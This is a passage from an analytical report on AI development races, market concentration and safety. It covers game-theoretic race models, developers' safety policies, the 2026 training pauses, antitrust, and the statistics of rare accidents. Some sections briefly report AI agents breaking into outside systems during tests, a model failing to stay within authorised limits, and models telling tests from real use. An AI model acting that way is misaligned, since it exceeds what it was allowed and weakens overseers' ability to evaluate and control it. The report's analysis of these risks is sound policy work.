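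The table also suggests that teams should not learn about one another's progress. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that whether this is safer depends on how decisive a lead is. The team that is ahead always wins in the earlier model, but in this one, which has two competitors, a lead of 0.2 might give a 55% or an 88% chance of winning, depending on how much luck matters. Competitors take fewer risks when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive.

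Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In his model every developer's system ends up in use, so the least cautious developer determines the risk for all. Each one decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its system. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. Developers stop loosening only when a further 1% would reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least

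α × π × (N − 1) / [N × (N + π)] percent,

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning relative to the harm from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly looser restrictions improve the odds of winning. A higher figure means more reckless developers. The table sets α to 1.

| Developers | Winning worth a tenth of the harm | Winning worth as much as the harm | Winning worth ten times the harm |
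|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.450 |

Polborn concludes that one developer would be safer than several, but that two rivals are the worst case, because with more rivals, slightly relaxing safety is less likely to change who wins. By his formula, two is the worst number only if winning is worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe, which is the natural assumption for someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction. If winning is worth ten times the harm, recklessness peaks at about four developers. Total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none.

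Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which more firms do make the race riskier. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool, they put more of the total into speed.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose from the technology. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if there is no disaster, but there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $200 billion. The winner expects to lose $80 billion. A firm that stays out expects to lose $120 billion, because the disaster would hit it too, so it prefers to race.

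The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of disaster, though more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the paper's authors work, giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could then make a concentrated market less safe, even if it would make a fragmented one safer.

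### How much could slower development achieve?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative calculation, three racing developers take 18 months to complete this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

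The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. His finding that the contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk therefore depends partly on his assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the share explained by the contest falls to 44%.

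Most of the remaining difference arises because each developer counts only its own share of the harm to the industry. With three equal developers, that share is a third. A merger that left two would raise it to half, and a monopolist would count all of it. But even the common rule in Gan's model leaves out harm to people outside the industry, so a monopolist with the same aims would still go faster than is best for society.

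In this model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers, because its rivals only partly slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments that rivals believe, because rivals then have less reason to hurry.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms would slow down without a merger or a government order. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk losing all future profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety knowledge. Together, the firms do better by keeping pace if racing brings a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace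 are both equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because a firm that does so can build a large lead before its rival responds. Two developers might therefore make each other safer by opening their laboratories to inspection, without merging. This assumes that both believe the danger is real, since a firm that thinks the risk is 1% a year will race even if the true figure is 20%.

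Ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, create different incentives. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI provider that supplies several competing companies, and excluded catastrophic risk. Accidents raise those companies' costs, so a safer AI model helps them take business from rivals. In a market of five companies with similar products, this competition might lead to 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit. That estimate assumes a product similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale and that quadrupling the training data halves the accident rate.

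But each company's profit is smaller when there are more of them. On the same assumptions, the companies' own incentives support 26% less safety training with five companies than with two. The provider's incentive grows with the number of companies, because one improvement benefits all its customers. The total therefore falls at first as companies enter the market and rises once there are many.

### Should there be a single Western project?

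Some people want to end the race between Western developers by combining them into one project, probably under government control. The project could pool computing power and safety researchers, and officials would need to supervise only one organisation. Supporters usually also want a lead over China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful. He argued that a large American lead would allow time to make the technology safe.

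Combining the Western developers would still leave a race with China, so it matters that the models disagree about races with few developers. In the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk by 25 to 60 percentage points. In Polborn's model, the same change makes developers more reckless unless the gain from winning is much larger than the loss from a catastrophe.

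A national project might also make the remaining rivalry more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 1 and nobody's capability known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two such teams have none. If the merger doubled the enmity between the two remaining teams, the chance would be 50%, and most of the benefit of having fewer teams would disappear.

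The Manhattan Project raced to build the first atomic bomb even though it was a single project under government control. Some of its physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The United States didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb, and Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. However, the country was at war, so delay was riskier than it would be for an AI project in peacetime.

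*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that the first to build human-level AI wins everything. People could still misuse AI that its developers control well, and smaller harms could build up over time. If developers lose less by coming second than race models assume, they have less reason to hurry and less to gain from a merger.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have no domestic competitor to limit what its leaders could do with the technology. It would also leave fewer outside experts who could recognise a hidden hazard, especially if the government classified the work. The case for a single project is strongest if Western companies are each other's most dangerous rivals and the government would be more careful than they are.

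A public project could instead operate alongside the companies. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances, even though it increases the number of developers. The new developer's goals can therefore matter more than the number of developers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies take rivals into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

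Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted its framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival had already created a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, and promised to press the US government for regulation.

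These clauses can be sensible. If a rival has already released a dangerous capability, a careful company may not protect anyone by withholding it. But if five companies each plan to relax their precautions when another does, one careless release could weaken precautions at all five. The same would be true with two companies.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy that dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects safety commitments. But the condition depends on the size of a developer's lead, so a market with two evenly matched companies could meet it as easily as one with five.

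Some releases in 2025 also looked hurried. In March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation, which followed about three weeks later. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests partly to automation, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the faster testing reflected better tools or less care.

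The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work in the long term.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

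OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

These decisions count against the view that no developer with rivals can risk waiting. But the incidents had already embarrassed the companies and exposed them to lawsuits and investigations, so pausing may have been in their own interest. Waiting is much harder when a danger has not yet caused visible harm, especially if most of the harm would fall on others.

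It is also unclear whether one company's pause led others to slow down. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said competition among model developers looked healthy. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he pointed to near-weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. People worried about a race would cite the same releases as evidence of one.

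On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan argues the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, even forcing every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

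### No common measure of safety spending

Developers don't publish comparable figures for safety spending or staff, so Gan had to assume that they spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. Even if they published figures, they could define safety differently. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company might count the cost as safety and another as product development. A count of safety researchers would also miss engineers who do safety work on other teams.

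Public promises are a poor guide to how AI developers behave. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future AI. By the time Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, OpenAI had disbanded it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on their safety practices. In its July 2025 index, it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades allow a rough comparison, but they partly reward disclosure and depend on the reviewers' judgement.

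### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the advance of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to help develop the tools for such a slowdown.

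Antitrust law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to delay their products may be illegally restricting competition. Anthropic asked for a waiver, while OpenAI thought none was needed. Ferguson objected, as did Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a reasonable argument, depending on what the companies want to agree on. Companies can already share some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. In 2014 US antitrust authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. But an agreement on when to release models, or how much computing power to use for training, is much closer to an agreement to limit output.

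Companies that agree to slow down could also use the time to raise prices or keep out new competitors. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A small developer might have to accept a limit that leaves the leaders permanently ahead. Developers could also agree not to compete on safety, as the German car makers did with cleaner exhausts.

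An exemption like the one proposed in Congress would therefore need to separate permission to share information about hazards or set minimum precautions from permission to limit what companies build. It could allow a temporary slowdown only under a regulator's supervision, and leave every company free to exceed the agreed precautions. Peer inspection in the nuclear industry also relied on a regulator's authority. Without outside supervision, the companies themselves would decide whether a delay serves the public or their profits.

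### The same rivals, different conduct

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led the field throughout 2025 and 2026, with Meta and xAI usually behind them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work. The number of leading companies hardly changed, so it can't explain changes in both directions. More capable models, the summer's incidents and pressure from governments are more likely explanations.

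Although the companies faced much the same competition, they published different amounts of safety information and set different conditions for relaxing their safeguards. Differences in their managers, finances and views of the danger probably explain part of this.

The safety policies show that rivals matter to the companies. This makes it more believable that a race reduces caution, as does Hill and Stein's finding that scientists do worse work when they fear losing a race. But a clause about one careless competitor does not show whether three companies would behave better than five. To learn that from the companies' conduct, researchers would need a merger, a departure or a new entrant that changed the number of leading developers for reasons unrelated to safety.

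## Why cause is hard to establish when accidents are rare

Even if two leading AI developers merged for reasons unrelated to safety, researchers might learn little by comparing their conduct before and after, because serious accidents are rare. Older industries have longer accident records, but their market structure and safety often influence each other or share a hidden cause. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and it means that a correlation between the two doesn't show that one affects the other.

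### How concentrated markets can look safer

Safer firms can win customers and so raise concentration. Suppose ten car makers each have 10% of a market, which gives an HHI of 1,000. Nine sell cars with 30 serious injuries a year per 100,000 cars, and one sells cars with 10, so the average for new cars is 28. Crash tests reveal the difference, and the safest maker grows to 40% of sales while the others shrink equally. The HHI doubles to 2,000 and average injuries fall to 22, although no company has become more careful. Newmark (2004), in *There You Go Again*, raised the same problem for studies of prices. Where sellers compete on quality, prices may be higher in concentrated markets because the best sellers have won more customers. The problem is milder where buyers can't tell which products are safer.

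Accidents can also reduce a firm's sales or drive it out of the market. In the year of a disaster, the firm responsible may lose sales, as Boeing did in 2019, which raises its rivals' market shares and makes concentration appear dangerous. If an unsafe firm closes, the remaining firms have better records, so concentration appears safe in later years. In Rose's sample, 11 of the 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or acquisitions. If their records were worse than average, the surviving airlines would look safer as a group even if none had become safer.

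Technology or regulation may affect both concentration and safety. Airbus (2023) credits new technologies with lowering accident rates. If large airlines can afford new aircraft more easily than small ones, the same technology may make flying safer and help the large airlines grow. In the food industry, The Packer's *USDA report examines agribusiness concentration and competition* describes retailers' requirements for suppliers, some of which call for new investment that can be harder on small producers and speed up consolidation. If food is safer where producers are more concentrated, these requirements may explain both the safety and the concentration.

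### A correlation across eighty industries

*Quality, Sunk Costs and Competition* (Crespi and Marette, 2009) compared 2,244 American products from more than eighty industries, using data from 1997 and 2002. In most industries, products were more likely to be of high quality when concentration was higher. This finding is among the broadest evidence on the question, and it fits the theory that large firms invest more in safety because they can spread the cost over more units.

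However, quality was also higher where fixed costs were higher. If a good product needs an expensive laboratory, few firms can afford to enter the market, and those that do will sell good products. A merger in an industry where no such laboratory is needed would raise concentration without improving quality. Crespi and Marette included fixed costs in their analysis, but industries also differ in how fast their technology changes and how strictly governments regulate them.

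A high-quality product isn't necessarily a safe one. A washing machine may earn a high rating because it cleans well, and ratings written for buyers seldom count harm to anyone else. The OECD notes that competition experts agree that quality matters but have found it difficult to include in their analysis.

### Why concentration has no single effect

In *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (2019), Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton made the more general objection that concentration has no single effect on prices. Costs, demand and regulation together determine how concentrated a market is, so the effect depends on why concentration changed.

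The same applies to safety. With four equal firms, the HHI is 2,500. It rises to 3,750 if two of them merge, and to 3,700 if the firm with the safest product grows to 55% of sales while the others shrink equally. The merger might make the firms less careful, but the growth of the safest firm makes the average customer safer. A regression that combines many such changes estimates their average effect, which may not predict the effect of either one.

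Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review*, argue that authorities should not use regressions of price on market concentration to predict what a merger will do. The 26 economists who wrote it, including Rose, Gaynor and Carl Shapiro, have spent years studying these markets. They still think economic theory supports the legal presumption that a merger in a concentrated market is likely to harm competition, even though these regressions can't measure the harm.

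### Using changes from outside the market

To get around endogeneity, researchers look for an instrument, something that changes competition but has no other connection with safety. Kessler and McClellan, for example, used the distance from patients' homes to each hospital. Researchers can use data to check whether an instrument noticeably affects concentration, but not whether it also affects safety in some other way, so readers have to judge how plausible that is.

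Tariffs are another source of outside variation in competition. *Competition and Quality Upgrading* measures competition in each country by its import tariffs in each industry, on the reasoning that high tariffs shield local firms. This avoids relying on market shares, but governments may protect industries because they are falling behind, in which case poor quality would have caused the tariff. The paper also infers a product's quality from how well it sells at a given price. That wouldn't work for safety that buyers can't see, because a dangerous product could sell as well as a safe one.

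Merger comparisons follow the merging firms and a similar group that didn't merge, before and after the deal. They assume that both groups would have changed in the same way without the merger. This is doubtful if a firm sells itself after a bad year. An airline that normally has one accident a year and happens to have three will probably go back to one, whoever owns it, and a new owner will seem to have made it safer. Authorities also try to block the mergers they expect to do most harm, so the mergers that researchers can study may be less harmful than the ones that were blocked.

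A reform can change competition for a whole industry, which removes the problem of firms choosing when to merge. But researchers still have to assume that the government didn't act because of a trend in safety and that nothing else changed safety at the same time. Reforms that reach different places in different years, such as the opening of US states to outside banks, provide more convincing evidence than reforms that reach everyone at once, such as airline deregulation. Other events that affect safety are less likely to follow the same staggered schedule.

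### How many accidents a study needs

A good comparison still needs enough accidents. Suppose two groups of airlines make the same number of flights, and one group's true accident rate is 20% higher. If the safer group can expect A accidents, the other can expect 1.2A, a gap of 0.2A. The observed gap varies by chance. If accidents follow the Poisson model that Rose used, its standard deviation is √(2.2A), the square root of the total expected accidents.

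Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For that, the expected gap must be about 2.8 standard deviations: 1.96 to pass the significance test, plus 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. Solving

0.2A = 2.8 × √(2.2A)

gives A ≈ 430. The table converts this and other cases into airline-years, where one airline-year is one airline observed for one year. It uses the averages in Rose's sample, which were 0.165 fatal accidents and 1.348 accidents of all kinds.

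| True difference in accident rate | Accidents needed in safer group | Airline-years per group, fatal accidents only | Airline-years per group, all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 10,000 | 1,220 |
| 20% | 430 | 2,600 | 320 |
| 50% | 78 | 475 | 58 |
| 100% | 24 | 145 | 18 |

Rose's whole sample covers thirty years and has 726 airline-years, which would give two groups of 363 if split in half. Groups that size are large enough to detect a 20% difference in all accidents, but far too small to detect the same difference in fatal ones. This is partly why she mainly studied fatal and non-fatal accidents together.

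A study with too few accidents will usually find no significant effect even if there is one. Several researchers before Rose found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, and she pointed out that their samples were too small to reveal much. Her own data were limited too, and the standard errors doubled when she analysed the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after it separately.

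Methods that deal with endogeneity make the shortage worse because they use only part of the variation in the data. For example, if an instrument has a correlation of 0.3 with concentration, a study needs roughly 11 times as much data (1/0.3²) for the same precision, so the number of accidents needed rises from 430 to about 4,800. The number of changes in market structure also matters, and a study of one merger has only one, however many flights it covers.

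### What zero accidents can show

When a group has no accidents in n independent trials, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n. If each trial has a small risk p, the chance of no accidents in n trials is about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to apply the rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in their clinical trials.

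Airbus' *2023, a year with no fatal accidents in commercial aviation* (2024) counts more than 32 million flights that year. By the rule of three, the true risk could still have been as high as 3 in 32 million, or about 1 in 11 million flights. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows four fatal accidents in 2024 and three in 2025. If the underlying average were 2.3 a year, as in these three years, about one year in ten would have none by chance. Airbus counts only jets, so its total excludes a propeller-driven airliner that crashed in Nepal in January 2023, killing all 72 people on board.

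The rule gives a higher limit for small firms because they make fewer flights. An airline that has made 50,000 flights a year for twenty years without a fatal accident has completed 1 million flights. Its true risk could still be as high as 3 fatal accidents per million flights, 32 times the limit for the world's jets in 2023. A clean record is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a new or small company is as safe as a dominant one.

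How hard people looked for harm also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is reassuring if 99% of residents answered but not if only 10% did.

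### Incidents, recalls and violations

To get larger numbers, researchers count less serious events. The airlines Rose studied had about 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures in the 1980s. At those rates, it takes about 5 million departures to observe 430 incidents, but about 143 million to observe 430 accidents.

The difficulty is that

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported.

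If a careful airline has 100 incidents and reports 90% of them, while a careless one has 150 and reports half, the records show 90 and 75, and the careless airline looks safer. Rose thought that safety-conscious airlines might report a larger share of their incidents. She found that small airlines reported about 30% fewer incidents per flight than medium-sized ones, and large airlines 17% fewer, but the data can't separate safer flying from less reporting.

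New technology can distort the counts too. In the mid-1980s, air traffic controllers got software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together, and the number of recorded near-collisions appeared to rise whether or not flying had become more dangerous. Rose could adjust for this because it affected all airlines in the same years. Random reporting errors make an estimate less precise but don't bias it. Reporting that changes with concentration is a more serious problem. If a merged company adopts the stricter of the two companies' reporting systems, its recorded incidents will jump just after the merger.

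Recalls depend on managers' decisions as well as on defects, as Ball and colleagues found with minor drug recalls. Reports of side effects depend on whether a doctor or patient chooses to send one, and official guidance warns against using them to calculate how common a side effect is. The number of violations recorded depends on how often inspectors visit. If a merger leaves a regulator with half as many firms and the same number of inspectors, each firm will get more inspections and probably more recorded violations, even if its factories haven't changed. Dividing violations by inspections helps, but not if inspectors mainly visit firms they already suspect. None of these counts include hazards that a company has successfully hidden.

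### Do small failures predict disasters?

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated in 1931 that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent big ones. That conclusion is reasonable when small and big accidents have the same causes. Rose thought that fatal and non-fatal airline accidents probably had the same causes, and in her data lower profits were associated with more of both.

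The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, shows how the assumption can fail. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent fires and explosions, but an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were well protected against them.

Many disasters need a malfunction and a failure of the systems meant to contain it, so that

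disasters per year = malfunctions per year × chance that the backup fails.

Suppose a plant has 100 malfunctions a year, and a malfunction causes a disaster only if the backup also fails, which happens once in 10,000 times. A disaster then happens about once in 100 years. If a new owner halves the malfunctions but neglects the backup, so that it fails once in 2,000 times, a disaster happens about once in 40 years. Researchers who count malfunctions will still report that the plant has become twice as safe.

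### Published results and the choice of market

Journals tend to prefer significant results, and this bias distorts the evidence more when samples are small. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 20%, and we expect 60 accidents in the safer group, about the number of fatal accidents in half of Rose's sample. A study would have only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed difference would have to be around 38%, nearly twice the true one, to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see an exaggerated effect.

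Researchers also choose how to measure competition, such as by the HHI, the number of firms or the distance to the nearest rival. If competition has no effect, a researcher who tries five unrelated measures has a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above the 5% for a single test. It's hard to say which side of the argument this helps, because journals would probably publish a surprising result in either direction.

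The definition of the market can matter just as much. If ten towns each have one hospital of the same size, the HHI is 10,000 in every town but 1,000 for the region. Patients who won't travel face a monopoly, but their market would look competitive in a regional study. The choice of definition can even reverse a trend. Studies based on what American companies produce have generally found rising concentration since the 1990s, while data on the products consumers choose between show it falling.

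### Questions to ask about a study

- Why did concentration change, and could safety have been the reason?
- What would have happened to safety without the change, and does the comparison group show it?
- How many accidents and how many separate changes in market structure does the result depend on?
- If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
- Could firms' reporting or regulators' inspections have changed along with concentration?
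- Do the events it counts have the same causes as the disaster that people fear?
- Does the market it defines match the choices that buyers had?
- Does the result hold with other reasonable measures of competition?

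## Which findings carry over to catastrophic harm from AI

Even a study that answers all of these questions well describes only one industry, and firms in another may have different reasons to be careful. Everyday and catastrophic harms from AI also need separate comparisons with other industries. Everyday harms, such as false legal advice or leaked data, resemble the failures of other products. A catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model's help or an AI system that escapes human control, could harm everyone and cost far more than any developer owns.

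The table compares the industries on seven conditions that affect how well customers, courts and regulators can keep firms careful. The entries are rough judgements, and conditions vary within each industry.

| | Buyers bear the harm | Buyers can see safety beforehand | Firm could pay for the worst outcome | Small failures give warning | Capable regulator | Race for a single prize | Correlated failures |
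|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Mostly | Barely | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Large jets | Partly | No | Usually | Partly | Partly | For each order | Yes |
| Cars (crashes) | Mostly | Partly | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Within a model |
| Drugs | Yes | No | Usually | Not always | Yes | In research | Within a product |
| Software | Partly | No | No | Partly | Barely | Sometimes | Yes |
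| Hospitals | Yes | Partly | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear plants | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Railroads | Rarely | No | Usually | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Banks | Partly | Barely | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI, everyday harms | Mostly | Partly | Usually | Yes | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
| AI, catastrophe | Along with everyone else | No | No | Unclear | Not yet | Perhaps | Perhaps |

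The two AI rows differ most in what customers reward. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition gives developers a reason to fix frequent errors. Chatbots that invent facts put customers off, so a developer that solved the problem would win business. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably win business. As evidence that developers neglect safety, Trout cites rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measured experts' opinions, though, not developers' spending.

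Small failures may not give warning of a catastrophe. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. It also notes that most risk management is still voluntary.

It is uncertain whether developers are racing for a single prize. In early 2025 investors valued xAI at about 800 times its annual revenue. This suggests that they expected a huge market, but it doesn't suggest that they expected only one company to win it. Trout points out that executives' beliefs about the prize matter more than the truth. Executives who think the winner will decide humanity's future will hurry even if they are wrong.

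### Sorting the findings

The findings most likely to apply to a catastrophe are those about harm to outsiders and about safety that buyers can't see. New York's inspection stations had little reason to consider the harm from dirty air, and a local monopoly would not have given them one. Likewise, an AI developer has little reason to consider harm to people who never use its products, even if it has no competitors. English hospitals in the 1990s and Boeing neglected safety that buyers couldn't see while competing on things they could, and AI developers are tempted to do the same. Hill and Stein's finding that racing lowers quality should also apply if developers believe that coming second is much worse than coming first. Peer inspection among nuclear operators is relevant too, because it worked best when a regulator could close a plant.

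Other findings apply only to everyday harms because they depend on customers being able to compare products and leave after a failure. These include the effects of crash ratings, faster patching by competing software vendors, and lower death rates at competing English hospitals after 2006. Tsoy's result that competition among companies using an AI model can raise safety investment is also limited to everyday harms, since his model excludes catastrophes. Klein and Leffler's reputation mechanism applies only partly to catastrophes. The prospect of losing future profits could deter a developer from risking one, but customers can't punish carelessness they discover only when the catastrophe happens.

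The numerical estimates don't carry over to catastrophic harm from AI. Rose's figures for airline profits and the railroad estimates come from mature industries with strong regulators, where most accidents were survivable. Those industries also became safer by investigating accidents and correcting their causes, which is impossible if the first serious accident is irreversible.

### How safe would a single developer have to be?

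Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

A single developer would be safer than the five together as long as its own risk stayed below 4.9%, even if it were more than four times as dangerous as any one of them. If two developers remained, each would have to keep its risk below about 2.5%.

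This is a strong argument for fewer developers because it can hold even if concentration makes firms less careful. But whether it holds depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | One developer is safer if its risk is below |
|---|---|
| Five independent risks of 1% | 4.9% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that would affect all five | 3.0% |
| All of it comes from such a cause | 1.0% |
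| Risks are independent, but the other developers could contain half of all failures | 2.5% |
| Two foreign rivals remain, each still at 1% | 4.9% |
| Two foreign rivals remain and hurry, so their risk rises to 2% each | 3.0% |
| The same, but their risk rises to 3% each | 0.9% |

Correlated failures weaken the argument for having fewer developers, because going from five developers to one doesn't remove a risk that all five share. Leading developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so they might all make the same mistake about how to control an advanced system. If they did, a single developer would reduce the risk only if it were safer than each of the five, whereas if failures were independent, it would only have to be safer than the five combined.

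The calculation also assumes that the single developer does no more work than each of the five did. If it took over all their work and was equally careful, it would run five 1% risks, and the total would still be 4.9%. If it avoided duplicate research and did only three times as much work as one of the five, the total would fall to 3.0% without any extra care. However, it could put all the computing power into one training run and build something more dangerous than any of the five could have built.

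A merger of American companies would leave their foreign rivals independent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. It puts the HHI for developers at about 490, the same as in a market of about twenty equal-sized developers. That number probably overstates how many could cause a catastrophe, since the count includes models less capable than the leaders'. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the market as highly concentrated among a few companies.

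If foreign rivals don't change their behaviour, the break-even point stays at 4.9%, but consolidation can't remove the 2% risk that two of them create together. If they hurry in response and each one's risk rises above about 3.5%, consolidation makes the world less safe even if the single American developer is perfectly safe. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider the response uncertain. A larger American lead might persuade China that racing is pointless or prompt it to speed up.

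### Liability and insurance

AI developers would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe, meaning they couldn't pay all the damages they owed. A developer worth $300 billion could pay 3% of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Five such developers merged into one could pay 15%, but even the merged company would pay nothing if nobody survived to sue.

Trout considers $20 billion the limit of commercial insurance for one company. In mid-2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but that many startups might go bankrupt. Some startups can probably pay more now. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes Anthropic's stock offering as potentially the largest ever. Trout concluded that overconfidence and the race for market share are bigger problems than the inability to pay. That conclusion depends partly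 on his choice of $20 billion, since a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost 500 times as much.

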